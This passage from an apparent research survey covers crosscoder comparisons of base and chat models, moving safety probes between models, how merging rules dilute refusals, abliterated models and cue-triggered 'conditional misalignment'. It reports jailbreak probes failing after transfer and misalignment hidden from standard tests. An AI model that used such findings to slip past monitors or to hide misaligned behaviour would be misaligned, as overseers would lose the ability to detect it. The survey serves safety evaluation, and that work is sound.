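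The two findings are compatible, because each model can have its own preferred axes even when the rotation between two models looks random. If coordinate 5 stands out in model A, coordinate 300 stands out in model B, and the rotation R maps one exactly onto the other, then R has a single entry of 1 among many small ones. Its distance from the identity stays near 32, and its distance from the nearest permutation falls by only about 0.03, the same size as the variation McCann reports. Looking for unusually large entries in R would be a better test.

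Guda's own experiments concern an axis that a model's weights define. The final output matrix has one row for each token, and Guda takes the row of the token that the model currently ranks highest. In 18 models with 7 to 120 billion parameters, the activations had a distinctive structure around this direction. On prompts that call for a one-word answer, a region with fewer than 20 effective dimensions held most of the structure relevant to the next token, however wide the model was. (Guda's method sorts directions partly by variance, so some of the ordering is built in.)

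Rotating the residual stream rotates this axis along with the activations, so researchers can use the axis as a reference point in any equivalent copy of the model, which they can't do with a coordinate number.

### Base and chat versions of one model

Fine-tuning usually starts from the base model's weights and changes them comparatively little, so base and chat versions largely share residual stream coordinates. McCann cites a 2024 result by Kissane and colleagues that sparse autoencoders transfer between such versions with only light fine-tuning.

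A long training run can still move the coordinates. McCann compared one Pythia model after 3,000 and 143,000 steps. The autoencoder from step 3,000 had an explained variance of −0.86 on the later activations, and a rotation raised it to 0.73. The rotation's distance from the identity was 16.8, equivalent to an average cosine of about 0.72 between each axis and its rotated version. This result covers only one layer of one model, but it suggests that the coordinates should be checked after heavy further training, even when models share an ancestor.

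To find what chat training changed, researchers use crosscoders, which Lindsey and colleagues introduced in 2024. A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder for two models at once. It computes one list of feature strengths f_j from both models' activations and gives every feature two directions:

- base activation ≈ the sum of f_j × d_j(base), plus a constant;
- chat activation ≈ the sum of f_j × d_j(chat), plus a constant.

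If d_j(base) is close to zero and d_j(chat) is not, the feature seems to exist only in the chat model, but chat training may not have created it.

### How crosscoders produced false chat-only features

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, found that many of these features also exist in the base model. The cause is the L1 penalty that the original crosscoder uses to keep its features sparse. For each feature it adds a multiple of

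f_j × (‖d_j(base)‖ + ‖d_j(chat)‖)

to the loss, and this can mislead in two ways.

A crosscoder's penalty on direction length can shrink a weak direction to zero. Suppose a feature fires with strength 1 and its concept has size a in one model. For a direction of length c, the loss is (a − c)² for reconstruction error plus, say, c for the penalty. The loss is lowest when c is a − ½, or 0 if a is below ½. A concept of size 2 in the chat model therefore gets a direction of length 1.5, while the same concept at size 0.4 in the base model gets a length of 0, so the crosscoder lists it as chat-only.

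The penalty also doesn't discourage splitting a shared concept, because it is the same for one feature with a direction in each model as for a chat-only feature and a base-only feature that fire together. Minder and colleagues found such pairs, with identical directions.

Latent Scaling measures how well a supposedly chat-only feature explains the base model's activations. For each model, it finds the multiple β of the feature's chat direction that best fits the activations, then takes the ratio β(base)/β(chat). A ratio near 0 means the feature is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means both models have it equally. Computing the ratio on the crosscoder's reconstruction error detects shrinkage, and computing it on the reconstruction detects splitting.

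In a comparison of the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, most of the L1 crosscoder's 3,176 chat-only features failed the check. A second crosscoder used BatchTopK, which drops the L1 penalty and keeps only the strongest features in each batch. A concept split into two features then takes up two of the limited places instead of one. Most of this crosscoder's chat-only features passed the check.

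The correction also changed which features mattered to behaviour. Minder and colleagues added features to the base model's activations and fed the result, without rotation, into the later layers of the chat model. They then measured how much this closed the gap to the chat model's own predictions over the first nine tokens they scored. With BatchTopK, the half of the features that looked most chat-specific closed 50% of the gap, and the other half closed 6%. With the L1 crosscoder, the features that looked most chat-specific closed no more of the gap than the rest.

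Several of the surviving features concern refusal. One fires on requests for harmful instructions, while another fires on hostility towards a nationality but not on a question about building a bomb. About 40% of the chat-only features fire mainly on the markers that separate the user's turns from the model's.

Weight symmetries did not cause the false features. The penalty depends only on the lengths of the directions, which stay the same when either model is rotated. An auditor can therefore handle the coordinates correctly and still wrongly conclude that safety tuning created a new concept. Even with the corrected crosscoder, an auditor cannot tell a new feature from an old one that now fires in different situations. The tests also covered only the middle layers of small models.

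### Learned maps between different architectures

A crosscoder gives each model its own directions, so the models need not share coordinates or have the same width. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) used this in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* to compare Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Alibaba's Qwen3-8B. They reserved 5% of the features for directions that only one of the models may use.

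To test the shared features, researchers translated steering vectors for sycophancy, evil and hallucination from Llama to Qwen. For each vector, they found the shared features whose Llama directions were most similar to it, then averaged those features' Qwen directions. The translated sycophancy vector made Qwen sycophantic in much the same way that the original affected Llama.

One of Qwen's own features was for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. Strengthening it turned a refusal to discuss Tiananmen Square into propaganda, and weakening it produced a more truthful answer. In a second comparison, the researchers found a feature in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B that controls refusals over copyright, a difference they had not known to look for.

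Most features reserved for one model reflected no meaningful difference in behaviour, and in tests with known answers, reserving features usually produced more false positives. The results also varied between training runs. All five crosscoders found the broad Communist Party feature, but narrower ones, such as a feature for Taiwan's status, appeared in only two or three. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore recommend using the method for screening, then testing the results separately. They also warn that an exclusive feature shows only that the other model has no linearly corresponding direction, and that the other model may still have the concept.

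Researchers can also map one model's activations directly onto another's. In *Atlas-Alignment*, Puri, Berend and colleagues (2025) started with a sparse autoencoder for Gemma 2 2B whose features already had written labels. They ran the same texts through Gemma and Llama 3.1 8B, fitted an orthogonal map between the two sets of activations, and used it to find features in Llama that encode a given concept. The mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the right feature always ranks first, was 0.97 for the orthogonal map and 0.03 for ordinary linear regression.

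Steering with translated features also worked. At the best strength, steering several Llama layers at once closed 85% of the gap between the usual share of on-topic outputs and 100%, compared with under 2% for random directions. The figure for GPT-2 was 24%. The orthogonal map's success doesn't show that these models are rotations of one another. Linear regression can overfit far more easily, and its results got worse as the training set grew beyond a certain size.

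For safety, the most relevant test is whether a monitor still works when moved to another model. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, Lee and Kondor (2026) trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's activations, on Qwen-2.5-7B. They then moved the probes to Mistral-7B, a model from another company, using a map fitted on unlabelled text. The scores below are AUROC, the probability that a monitor ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance.

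| Monitor | On Qwen-2.5-7B | Moved to Mistral-7B | Moved to an untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 0.976 | 0.926 | 0.580 |
| Jailbreaking | 0.974 | 0.669 | 0.522 |
| Harmful content | 0.791 | 0.773 | 0.632 |
| Sentiment | 0.975 | 0.972 | 0.511 |
| Moderation | 0.890 | 0.820 | 0.512 |

Four of the five monitors lost little performance, but the jailbreak monitor went from excellent to poor. A developer could not have predicted this from its score on Qwen, so every monitor moved to a new model needs labelled tests on that model.

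Lee and Kondor also used the moved probes to choose one of eight answers that Mistral wrote to each prompt. The share of harmful requests that Mistral complied with fell from 73.8% to 58.4%.

Lee and Kondor prefer a map that keeps only the directions that at least one source probe reads. They argue that a map of the full activations can hide the fact that no probe covers a concept. On Mistral, for example, a privacy monitor outside the original set scored 0.929 with the full map and 0.677 with the restricted one. They count such cases as "silent failures" because nothing had certified them in advance, but the full map's monitor worked, and a developer with some labelled data would see that.

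### Should explanations survive a change of coordinates?

Lee and Kondor also give the argument for demanding this. If two models give the same outputs, a property that one can read off the first should be readable from the second. At the final layer they prove how the two must be related. Let γ(x) and γ′(x) be the final activations for input x, and Λ and Λ′ the output matrices, without biases. Assume that both matrices have full rank d, the width of the activations, and that the activations γ(x) span all d dimensions. Equal scores mean

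Λ′γ′(x) = Λγ(x) for every x.

Since Λ′ has full rank, some matrix undoes it, so γ′(x) = Mγ(x) for a single matrix M. Substituting this gives Λ′M = Λ, and because Λ has full rank, M must be invertible. With biases, the relation can also include a constant shift.

To support claims about the information in a model rather than its coordinates, a probe family should therefore stay the same under all such changes of coordinates. Lee and Kondor prove that the only finite-dimensional families that do so are polynomials up to some fixed degree; linear probes are the degree 1 case. Probes limited to a few chosen coordinates do not qualify. In one test, a quadratic probe restricted to 50 products of coordinates did far worse than guessing the mean after a change of coordinates, while the full quadratic probe carried over exactly.

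In *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries*, Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) go further and propose defining interpretability itself by symmetries. However, their symmetries mostly concern how a model's terms translate into a human user's terms.

One objection is that the proof covers only the final layer. As Lee and Kondor acknowledge, two models with equal outputs can do different things in earlier layers, so there may be no linear map between their middle layers. Requiring a monitor to survive a rotation can also be too strict. A monitor that reads three particular coordinates of a deployed model works as long as nobody changes that model's weights. It needs to survive a rotation only if its makers want to use it on another checkpoint or claim that it found something the model represents rather than a quirk of its coordinates.

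Invariance also doesn't make an explanation unique. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough to check every candidate explanation. One had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. XOR can be built from simpler steps in more than one way, for example as "a or b, but not both" or as "a without b, or b without a".

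They found many parts of the network that computed XOR perfectly on their own, and several valid interpretations of what the neurons in a single part did. They also started from two candidate algorithms and looked for neurons that tracked their intermediate steps. Both algorithms passed the standard causal test perfectly, each in several places in the network. In this test, researchers change an intermediate value in the algorithm and the corresponding neurons in the network, then check whether the outputs still agree.

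These explanations all describe one network with fixed weights, so matching or rotating cannot remove the ambiguity. If two researchers explain refusals in two models differently, the models may still work alike, because both explanations might fit either model.

Méloux and colleagues discuss whether it matters that several explanations can fit the same network equally well. On a pragmatic view it doesn't, as long as each explanation predicts what the model does and how it responds to interventions. Those who want a single explanation can adopt stricter criteria or require several kinds of evidence to agree. Tiny logic networks may also be unusually ambiguous, since they have so few possible inputs to tell explanations apart. The pragmatic view is enough for a developer who wants to steer a model and can test the result, but it is less adequate for someone certifying a model's safety, because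 explanations that agree on every tested input can still predict different behaviour on an untested one.

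## Merging safety-tuned models that share an ancestor

Developers who merge language models usually start from several fine-tuned versions of one checkpoint, perhaps to combine one version's skill at mathematics with another's refusals. These versions normally keep the checkpoint's neuron order, so their weights already correspond, but the changes from fine-tuning can still conflict.

### Four ways to combine task vectors

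Let t₀ be the ancestor's weights and θ₁, …, θₙ the weights of n fine-tuned versions. The task vector of version i is τᵢ = θᵢ − t₀. Averaging gives

merged = (θ₁ + … + θₙ)/n = t₀ + (τ₁ + … + τₙ)/n.

Task arithmetic adds up the task vectors and multiplies the sum by an adjustable number λ:

merged = t₀ + λ(τ₁ + … + τₙ).

With λ = 1/n, this is plain averaging. Developers can also give each task vector its own coefficient, and a negative coefficient subtracts what a model learned.

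Under both rules, opposite changes to the same weight cancel. TIES (trim, elect sign and merge) tries to prevent this in three steps:

1. In each task vector, keep only the largest entries, for example the top 10%, and set the rest to zero.
2. For each weight, add up the entries that remain. The sign of the total is the elected sign.
3. For each weight, average the entries that have the elected sign and ignore the others. Multiply the result by λ and add it to t₀.

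Implementations differ in the last step. The formula in *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (Hitit, Girrbach and Akata, 2025) divides by the total number of models instead of the number that agree, so a change that appears in only one of twelve models shrinks to a twelfth of its size.

DARE (drop and rescale) sets each entry of a task vector to zero with probability p and divides the surviving entries by 1 − p, which keeps each entry's expected value unchanged. The thinned task vectors overlap less and can then be combined using any of the other rules.

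Suppose safety tuning changes three weights by (0.6, 0.4, 0.1) and mathematics training changes them by (−0.8, 0.2, 0.1). The two changes to the first weight have opposite signs.

| Rule | Change to the ancestor's three weights |
|---|---|
| Averaging | −0.1, 0.3, 0.1 |
| Task arithmetic, λ = 1 | −0.2, 0.6, 0.2 |
| TIES, keeping two entries per model, λ = 1 | −0.8, 0.3, 0 |
| DARE with p = ½, then averaging (one possible draw) | 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 |

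Averaging leaves the first weight slightly below its original value, although safety tuning had raised it by 0.6. TIES avoids this cancellation by discarding the smaller change, regardless of which one matters for refusals. Here it discards the change from safety tuning. The DARE draw shown kept the safety change to the first weight and dropped the mathematics change, but another draw could do the reverse.

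### Why developers skip matching

Hitit and colleagues leave out matching because all their checkpoints come from a common base. Song and Zheng (2026) give the usual explanation in their survey, *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*. They say matching is unnecessary in such cases because pretraining ties each neuron to a role, which fine-tuning preserves.

The triangle inequality makes this precise. Take two models with weights t₀ + a and t₀ + b, and let P be any reordering of the second model's neurons. In the existing order, the distance between the models is

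‖(t₀ + a) − (t₀ + b)‖ = ‖a − b‖ ≤ ‖a‖ + ‖b‖.

Reordering preserves lengths, so ‖Pb‖ = ‖b‖. After the reordering, the distance is

‖(t₀ + a) − P(t₀ + b)‖ = ‖(t₀ − Pt₀) + a − Pb‖ ≥ ‖t₀ − Pt₀‖ − ‖a‖ − ‖b‖.

The second distance is larger than the first whenever

‖t₀ − Pt₀‖ > 2(‖a‖ + ‖b‖).

If this holds for every P that moves any neuron, the existing order is the best match, and a perfect search would return it.

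As a rough estimate, suppose each feed-forward neuron has 10,000 incoming and outgoing weights with a typical size of 0.02, so its weight vector has length 0.02 × √10,000 = 2. Two unrelated neurons have nearly perpendicular vectors, which are about 2.8 apart, and swapping them moves t₀ by about 2.8 × √2, or 4. The condition therefore requires ‖a‖ + ‖b‖ to be below about 2. Chen and colleagues' ordinary fine-tuning of Qwen2.5-7B moved the weights by either 0.25, which would meet the condition if both models moved that far, or 3.14, which would not.

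Failing the condition doesn't mean that the order is wrong, because it compares a change to the whole model with a swap of only two neurons. Applying the same argument to each neuron gives a much weaker requirement. Let uᵢ be the ancestor's weights into and out of neuron i, and aᵢ and bᵢ the changes to them. Pairing neuron i with itself gives a distance of at most ‖aᵢ‖ + ‖bᵢ‖, while pairing it with neuron j gives at least ‖uᵢ − uⱼ‖ − ‖aᵢ‖ − ‖bⱼ‖. The existing order is therefore the best one for a feed-forward layer if every pair of neurons satisfies

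‖uᵢ − uⱼ‖ > 2‖aᵢ‖ + ‖bᵢ‖ + ‖bⱼ‖.

An update of length 3.14, spread evenly over half a million neurons, changes each neuron by about 0.004. The right-hand side is then about 0.02, compared with 2.8 on the left. Even two updates of length 152 each, the distance from Qwen2.5-7B to its official long-context version, would raise the right-hand side to only about 0.9.

Long or heavy fine-tuning can still break the requirement, especially if it concentrates large changes in a few neurons. Neurons that start out nearly identical are also a problem. One training run might turn neuron 5 into a detector of harmful requests, while another does the same to its near-copy, neuron 9. Averaging the two models without reordering their neurons then weakens both detectors. Some mixture-of-experts models are especially prone to this because their developers create the experts by copying a single network.

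The argument is weaker for other symmetries. Some rotations of the residual stream barely move t₀, so the condition can't hold for all of them. But the same inequality shows that a rotation can improve the match only if it moves t₀ by at most 2(‖a‖ + ‖b‖). After light fine-tuning this bound is small, so rotating can improve the match only a little. After long training the bound is loose, and matching an early checkpoint of McCann's Pythia model to the final one did take a substantial rotation. The argument doesn't cover rescaling, because rescaling doesn't preserve lengths.

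Being close in weight space also helps the average directly. Song and Zheng give the bound

L(average) − ½[L(A) + L(B)] ≤ (M/8)‖A − B‖²,

where M is an upper limit on how sharply the loss can curve in any direction. They assume that both models are near a minimum of the loss, but the bound holds without that assumption. It doesn't guarantee a good merge in practice, since M can be enormous: Chen and colleagues found directions in which even a small step ruins a model. And, like any bound on average loss, it says little about refusals.

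### Mismatched neurons, conflicting updates and dilution

Averaging two models whose neurons don't match can remove an ability that both models have. For example, the two-neuron network introduced at the start returns x, and so does its copy with the neurons swapped, but the average of the two returns 0.

Now suppose the neurons stay in order. One fine-tuning run changes the outgoing weights from (1, −1) to (1.5, −1.5), so that the network computes 1.5x, and another changes them to (0.5, −0.5), so that it computes 0.5x. The average computes x again, because the two updates cancel and leave the ancestor's function intact. Reordering the neurons can't resolve this conflict, and swapping one model's neurons before averaging would make the output 0 again.

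A merge can also weaken a behaviour even when the models' updates don't conflict. Averaging a safety-tuned model t₀ + a with its unchanged ancestor t₀ gives t₀ + a/2. If half the safety update isn't enough to produce refusals, the merged model won't refuse.

Developers can test for each cause, starting with weight matching. If matching keeps the existing neuron order, reordered neurons are an unlikely explanation. They can then apply the safety update alone, at the strength it has in the merge. If the model stops refusing harmful requests, dilution is enough to explain the failure. If it still refuses them, the other updates are probably interfering. The way the merged model fails also helps identify the cause. Fluent writing with fewer refusals suggests dilution or interference, while a collapse in performance across tasks suggests mismatched neurons or a merging rule that moved the weights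 too far.

### Merging to restore refusals

In 2024, Hammoud and colleagues warned in *Model Merging and Safety Alignment: One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch* that popular merging methods pass on misalignment along with expertise. They proposed generating safety examples and using them to choose the merging coefficients, which treats refusing harmful requests as a skill to preserve.

When all the parent models are reasonably safe, an ordinary merge may have little effect on safety. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Safe Models Merge into Danger*, tested such merges as a baseline on AdvBench's 520 harmful requests. Two Llama 2 models gave harmful responses to 3.1% and 8.1% of the requests, and their merge did so for 1.9%. Two Llama 3 models had rates of 1.0% and 1.9%, and their merge had a rate of 3.1%. Two Mistral models had rates of 25.0% and 21.9%, and their merge had a rate of 24.0%.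 Each Llama merge differs from its nearest parent by only about six requests, so these differences may be noise.

Several methods use merging to repair a model that lost some of its refusals during fine-tuning. The simplest, in *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning* (2024), mixes the fine-tuned model with the aligned model it came from and needs no extra safety data. If the aligned model has weights t₀ and makes up a share s of the mixture, the result is

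(1 − s)(t₀ + a) + s·t₀ = t₀ + (1 − s)a.

Mixing a fine-tuned model with the safety-tuned model it came from scales down the fine-tuning update, so the developer recovers refusals but loses some of the new skill. Mixing an instruction-tuned model with its base, as Hu and colleagues did in their sweep, scales down the safety tuning instead.

In *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors Provides Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs*, Thakkar, Fournier and colleagues combine an update for a specialist field with a separate alignment update. They report that the resulting specialist models are safer and remain useful.

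SafeMERGE tries to lose less of the new skill by changing only some layers. Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025), in *SafeMERGE*, used LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights and learns a compact update for each chosen matrix. They started from an aligned chat model and trained two sets of updates, one on the new task and one on examples of safe responses to harmful prompts. They then compared the task update with the change that the original developers' alignment training had made. For each layer:

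1. Subtract the unaligned model's weights from the aligned model's to get V, and form C = VVᵀ/‖V‖.
2. Let F be the task update. Compute the cosine similarity between F and CF. Multiplying by C emphasises the output directions that alignment training changed most.
3. If the similarity is below a chosen threshold, replace F with αF + (1 − α)G, where G is the safety update and α is between 0 and 1. Otherwise keep F.

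The experiments tested Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen-2-7B-Instruct after fine-tuning on school mathematics (GSM8K) or biomedical questions (PubMedQA). Another model judged whether their responses to the harmful prompts in DirectHarm were harmful. Each cell shows task accuracy, then the share of harmful responses, both in percent.

| Model and task | Original | Fine-tuned | RESTA | SafeLoRA | SafeMERGE |
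|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, mathematics | 22.7 / 5.0 | 27.4 / 27.8 | 24.9 / 7.5 | 26.2 / 10.2 | 27.0 / 7.5 |
| Llama-2, biomedicine | 55.2 / 5.0 | 72.6 / 12.5 | 57.1 / 5.8 | 71.4 / 10.7 | 72.2 / 8.1 |
| Qwen-2, mathematics | 58.4 / 18.2 | 70.1 / 25.3 | 60.7 / 18.8 | 74.4 / 22.3 | 72.9 / 8.2 |
| Qwen-2, biomedicine | 73.6 / 18.2 | 79.6 / 26.0 | 75.8 / 18.5 | 82.8 / 19.5 | 80.3 / 8.5 |

RESTA uses task arithmetic to restore safety, while SafeLoRA projects suspect layers onto the alignment directions instead of merging them. SafeMERGE offers the best overall compromise between safety and accuracy. RESTA was safer on the Llama-2 biomedical task but lost almost all of the accuracy gained in fine-tuning. Djuhera and colleagues write that SafeMERGE had the highest accuracy on Qwen-2, but their results show that SafeLoRA was more accurate on both tasks.

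On Qwen-2, SafeMERGE also gave less than half as many harmful responses as the original model. Merging back towards the original would at best be expected to restore the original rate, so part of the benefit must come from the new safety training. A simpler alternative, mixing safety examples into the fine-tuning data, worked as well as SafeMERGE for Llama-2 on mathematics (7.5% harmful responses) but hardly helped on biomedicine (12.2%).

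Djuhera and colleagues also tried other merging rules. DARE did about as well as plain weighted averaging. TIES worked for Llama-2 on mathematics but not in the other three cases, even though all the updates shared an ancestor.

### Helpful, honest and harmless at once

Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Mix Data or Merge Models?*, compared merging with the more usual approach of training one model on all the data. They trained five versions each of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 on preference data (pairs of better and worse answers). Each version's data covered helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness, or helpfulness with one of the other two. They then merged each model's five versions using twelve existing rules and their own, RESM, which splits each version's weight changes into singular components, favors versions with unusually large changes, and chooses how many components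 to keep in each layer.

The overall gain below is the mean of the relative improvements in helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness over the original Llama-3 model. SaladBench measures safety on harmful requests, and OR-Bench measures how well a model avoids refusing harmless ones. Higher is better in every column.

| Llama-3 version | SaladBench | OR-Bench | Honesty | Overall gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
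| Original | 91.2 | 27.0 | 53.5 | – |
| Best data mixture | 92.1 | 50.1 | 55.6 | 10.2% |
| Averaging | 91.7 | 41.5 | 57.8 | 7.4% |
| Task arithmetic | 91.4 | 28.3 | 57.3 | 2.8% |
| TIES | 89.1 | 29.1 | 54.3 | 0.5% |
| DARE | 91.9 | 38.8 | 57.0 | 6.2% |
| RESM | 89.9 | 69.3 | 58.2 | 15.0% |

Yang and colleagues conclude that merging can match or beat data mixing. RESM does so on their combined measure, but all four standard merging rules in the table do worse than the best data mixture.

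The combined measure also obscures a loss of safety. RESM's harmlessness score, which averages SaladBench and OR-Bench, is 34.7% above the original's, and this increase accounts for more than three quarters of its overall gain. All of the increase comes from OR-Bench, because the merged model refuses far fewer harmless requests. That is valuable because the original refused too many, but the merged model is slightly less safe on harmful requests. A developer whose main concern is harmful requests would choose the data mixture.

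RESM made Mistral safer on harmful requests, although the same merging recipe made another model slightly less safe. Mistral's SaladBench score rose from 78.1 to 84.3 and its OR-Bench score from 74.7 to 80.3, while its honesty score fell from 62.2 to 61.5. The overall gain was 3.4%, compared with 1.5% for the best data mixture.

Some of the conflict was already in the training data. Training Llama-3 on honesty alone lowered its OR-Bench score from 27.0 to 22.0, and training Mistral on harmlessness alone lowered its honesty score from 62.2 to 59.0. Reordering neurons cannot remove these trade-offs, because each appears within a single model.

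### Merging whatever is available

People who download models from public sites often can't choose versions with clearly separate purposes. Hitit and colleagues reproduced this situation with four ancestors from the Llama and Qwen3 families, each with 3 to 8 billion parameters. For each ancestor, they collected twelve public fine-tuned versions and merged random selections of 2 to 12. They tested the merged models on sixteen benchmarks of reasoning and general knowledge.

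Task arithmetic was the only rule with worthwhile gains. Merging two models gave no average improvement over the ancestor, but merging all twelve raised accuracy by about one percentage point. The figure for TIES was 0.1 points. Two rules based on singular values did harm: TSV-Merge lowered accuracy by 2.4 points and Iso-C by 5.4. (Hitit and colleagues' formula for task arithmetic adds the updates at full strength, but their discussion describes the method as averaging them. With twelve models, those differ by a factor of twelve.)

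TSV-Merge's bad results are surprising because a version of it ranked second to RESM in the Llama-3 comparison by Yang and colleagues. One explanation is that Yang and colleagues merged models trained for a few defined purposes, while Hitit and colleagues merged random ones. When Hitit and colleagues merged only mathematics and medical models, performance barely fell on either subject. Every set of models in their study shared an ancestor, so conflicting updates explain the difference better than mismatched neurons do.

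How far a merge moves the weights from the ancestor also matters. TSV-Merge and Iso-C moved them a distance of 100 to more than 300, while the other rules generally stayed within 50. Hitit and colleagues suggest that the larger moves take the weights outside the region where models can safely be averaged.

They did not test safety, but each set of twelve models includes at least one "abliterated" model, whose makers edited its weights to remove refusals. The set for the smallest Llama model also includes a safety-tuned version. A random six of the twelve will include any given model half the time, so anyone who merges this way for accuracy will often include an update that removes refusals, and the benchmarks would not show its effect.

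### Emergent misalignment after merging

Emergent misalignment makes the effect of merging harder to test because the harmful behaviour spreads beyond the subject of the training data. For example, a model fine-tuned on bad medical advice may give hostile or dangerous answers to questions unrelated to medicine. In *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging*, Zhou and Rodolà (2026) measured how the trained behaviour and the broader misbehaviour survive merging.

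The experiments used Qwen2.5-14B and Llama-3.1-8B models with LoRA updates trained on bad medical advice or risky financial advice. A judge model scored the answers to general questions and to questions on the trained subject. Each misaligned model was merged either with the other misaligned model or with a model trained on an unrelated, benign task, whose update was rescaled to the same length.

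The table gives the share of broad misalignment that remained after merging. With a misaligned partner, 100% would mean the merged model's rate lay on a straight line between its parents' rates. With a benign partner, 100% is the misaligned model's rate before merging.

| Partner's share of the merge | Qwen, misaligned partner | Qwen, benign partner | Llama, misaligned partner | Llama, benign partner |
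|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 89% | 78% | 92% | 77% |
| 20% | 91% | 62% | 86% | 45% |
| 30% | 83% | 37% | 88% | 19% |
| 40% | 96% | 10% | 83% | 5% |
| 50% | 95% | 1% | 92% | 1% |

Merging two models with different harmful training produced a model almost as broadly misaligned as they were. When a harmfully trained model was merged with a benign one, broad misalignment fell quickly as the benign model's share increased, and almost none was left at equal shares.

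The trained behaviour survived merging better than the broad misalignment did. When the benign partner made up 40% of the merge, the Qwen medical model kept 10% of its broad misalignment but 37% of its tendency to give bad medical advice. Across the four misaligned models and seven mixing levels, the trained behaviour survived significantly better in 22 of 28 comparisons, and the broad misalignment in none. If such a model originally gave misaligned answers to 30% of general questions and 60% of medical ones, this merge would reduce the rates to 3% and about 22%. A developer who ran only the general test could conclude that the problem was nearly solved.

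The result depends heavily on the partner. Zhou and Rodolà saw the same pattern with a mathematics update at its natural size, but a partner trained on retrieval was so strongly aligned that a 10% share removed both behaviours.

They also tried to explain why the broad misalignment disappears first. Keeping the largest 25% of the entries in a Qwen model's update preserved 74% of the broad misalignment and 86% of the trained behaviour, while keeping a random 25% preserved neither. They conclude that the direction of the update matters and its size does not, but their results also fit a simpler explanation based on size. Keeping a random 60% of the entries without rescaling retains only about 60% of the update's strength along its original direction, and so does a merge that gives an unrelated model a 40% share. In the Qwen models, both left roughly a third of the trained behaviour and about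 a tenth or less of the broad misalignment. Perhaps broad misalignment needs a stronger update than the trained behaviour does. Merging two misaligned models might preserve more of that strength because their updates point partly in the same direction.

The merging rule also matters. When the benign partner had a 10% share, plain weighted merging kept 85% each of the broad misalignment and the trained behaviour in the Qwen model, and DARE did about the same. TIES kept 48% of the broad misalignment and 66% of the trained behaviour. TIES weakens useful updates too, so this doesn't make it a safety method. All these merges used LoRA updates, so the figures may differ for models whose developers changed every weight.

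Merging also failed to create a useful ability that neither parent had. Zhou and Rodolà studied activation oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. In 23.7% of cases, an oracle trained on two tasks together recovered a secret word that the other model was hiding. Oracles trained on either task alone succeeded in at most 9.5% of cases, and the best merge of those two succeeded in 12.6%. On Qwen3-8B, the best weighted sum of the two parents' updates captured only 37% of the squared length of the jointly trained update, and no choice of coefficients could capture the rest. Developers who want such an auditing tool will probably have to train it on both tasks together.

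### Why a merged model needs its own tests

Li and colleagues showed that merging models that each pass safety tests can produce an unsafe model.

A merged model can also pass a standard test but give misaligned answers when the prompt contains a certain cue. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, showed this with mixed training data instead of merged weights. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful conversations. On standard questions, under 0.4% of its answers were misaligned, even when insecure code made up 90% of the data. But when the instructions also asked the model to format its answers as Python code, the rate was 22.3% with 20% insecure code in the mix and 25.0% with 90%.

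Training first on insecure code and then on 10,000 benign examples left the same weakness. In another experiment, poisonous fish recipes made up 20% of the training data, and the rest were normal recipes. The model gave no misaligned answers to a question about being bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the question mentioned a fishing trip.

Nobody has shown that averaging weights hides misalignment in exactly this way. Zhou and Rodolà's results come close, because a diluted medical model appears nearly free of misalignment on general questions but still gives bad advice on medical ones. Tests of a merged model should therefore include the subjects and formats each parent was trained on, when its developers disclose them.

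The published safety results for merges also come mostly from tests with fixed lists of prompts. *When Skills Meet Safety* (2026) criticizes earlier work for this, including the method of Thakkar and colleagues, and calls for adaptive tests, in which the tester changes the prompts in response to the model's answers. For example, SafeMERGE's harmful-response rate of about 8% on DirectHarm does not measure how often a persistent attacker would succeed.

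## Merging and moving updates between models with different coordinates

Models fine-tuned from the same checkpoint normally keep its neuron order, so developers can average them without matching neurons first. This stops working if someone has applied a symmetry transformation to one of the models, or if the models come from separate pretraining runs. A symmetry transformation has an exact inverse, but separately pretrained models can generally be matched only approximately.

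### Rewrites that block merging

Some developers want to publish a fine-tuned model without letting others merge it into their own. *Disrupting Model Merging* (Wei, Yu and Sakuma, 2025) proposes PaRaMS, a defence that uses weight symmetries to prevent this. It reorders the neurons of each feed-forward layer to put the weights as far as possible from those of the public ancestor. Inside each attention head, it multiplies every query coordinate by a random number and divides the matching key coordinate by the same number. It rescales the values and outputs in the same way. The model still computes the same function, but its weights no longer correspond to those of related models.

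*Model Unmerging* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) presents MergeLock, which changes only the attention layers but changes them more. For each head, it draws two random invertible matrices and applies one to the query-key pair and the other to the value-output pair. Anyone who knows these matrices can use them as a key to restore the original weights.

Wang and colleagues tested both defences on CLIP, a family of models trained on captioned images. They fine-tuned one CLIP model on each of eight image classification tasks and merged the models in pairs by task arithmetic, with one model in each pair protected. They then tried to restore the merge by matching. The table gives the mean accuracy over all pairs, in percent.

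| Defence | Merged as released | Merged after matching |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85 | – |
| PaRaMS | 10 | 85 |
| MergeLock | 6 | 11 |

PaRaMS also disrupts merges of language models. Wei and colleagues merged a Llama 2 model that classifies emotions with one trained to follow instructions. The merged model scored 97.6% on the emotion task without the defence and 21.4% with it. When they merged only LoRA updates, which PaRaMS can rescale but not reorder, accuracy fell less, from 96.1% to 52.7%. (Llama 2 uses rotary positions, so the query-key rescaling is exact only if both coordinates of a plane share one factor.)

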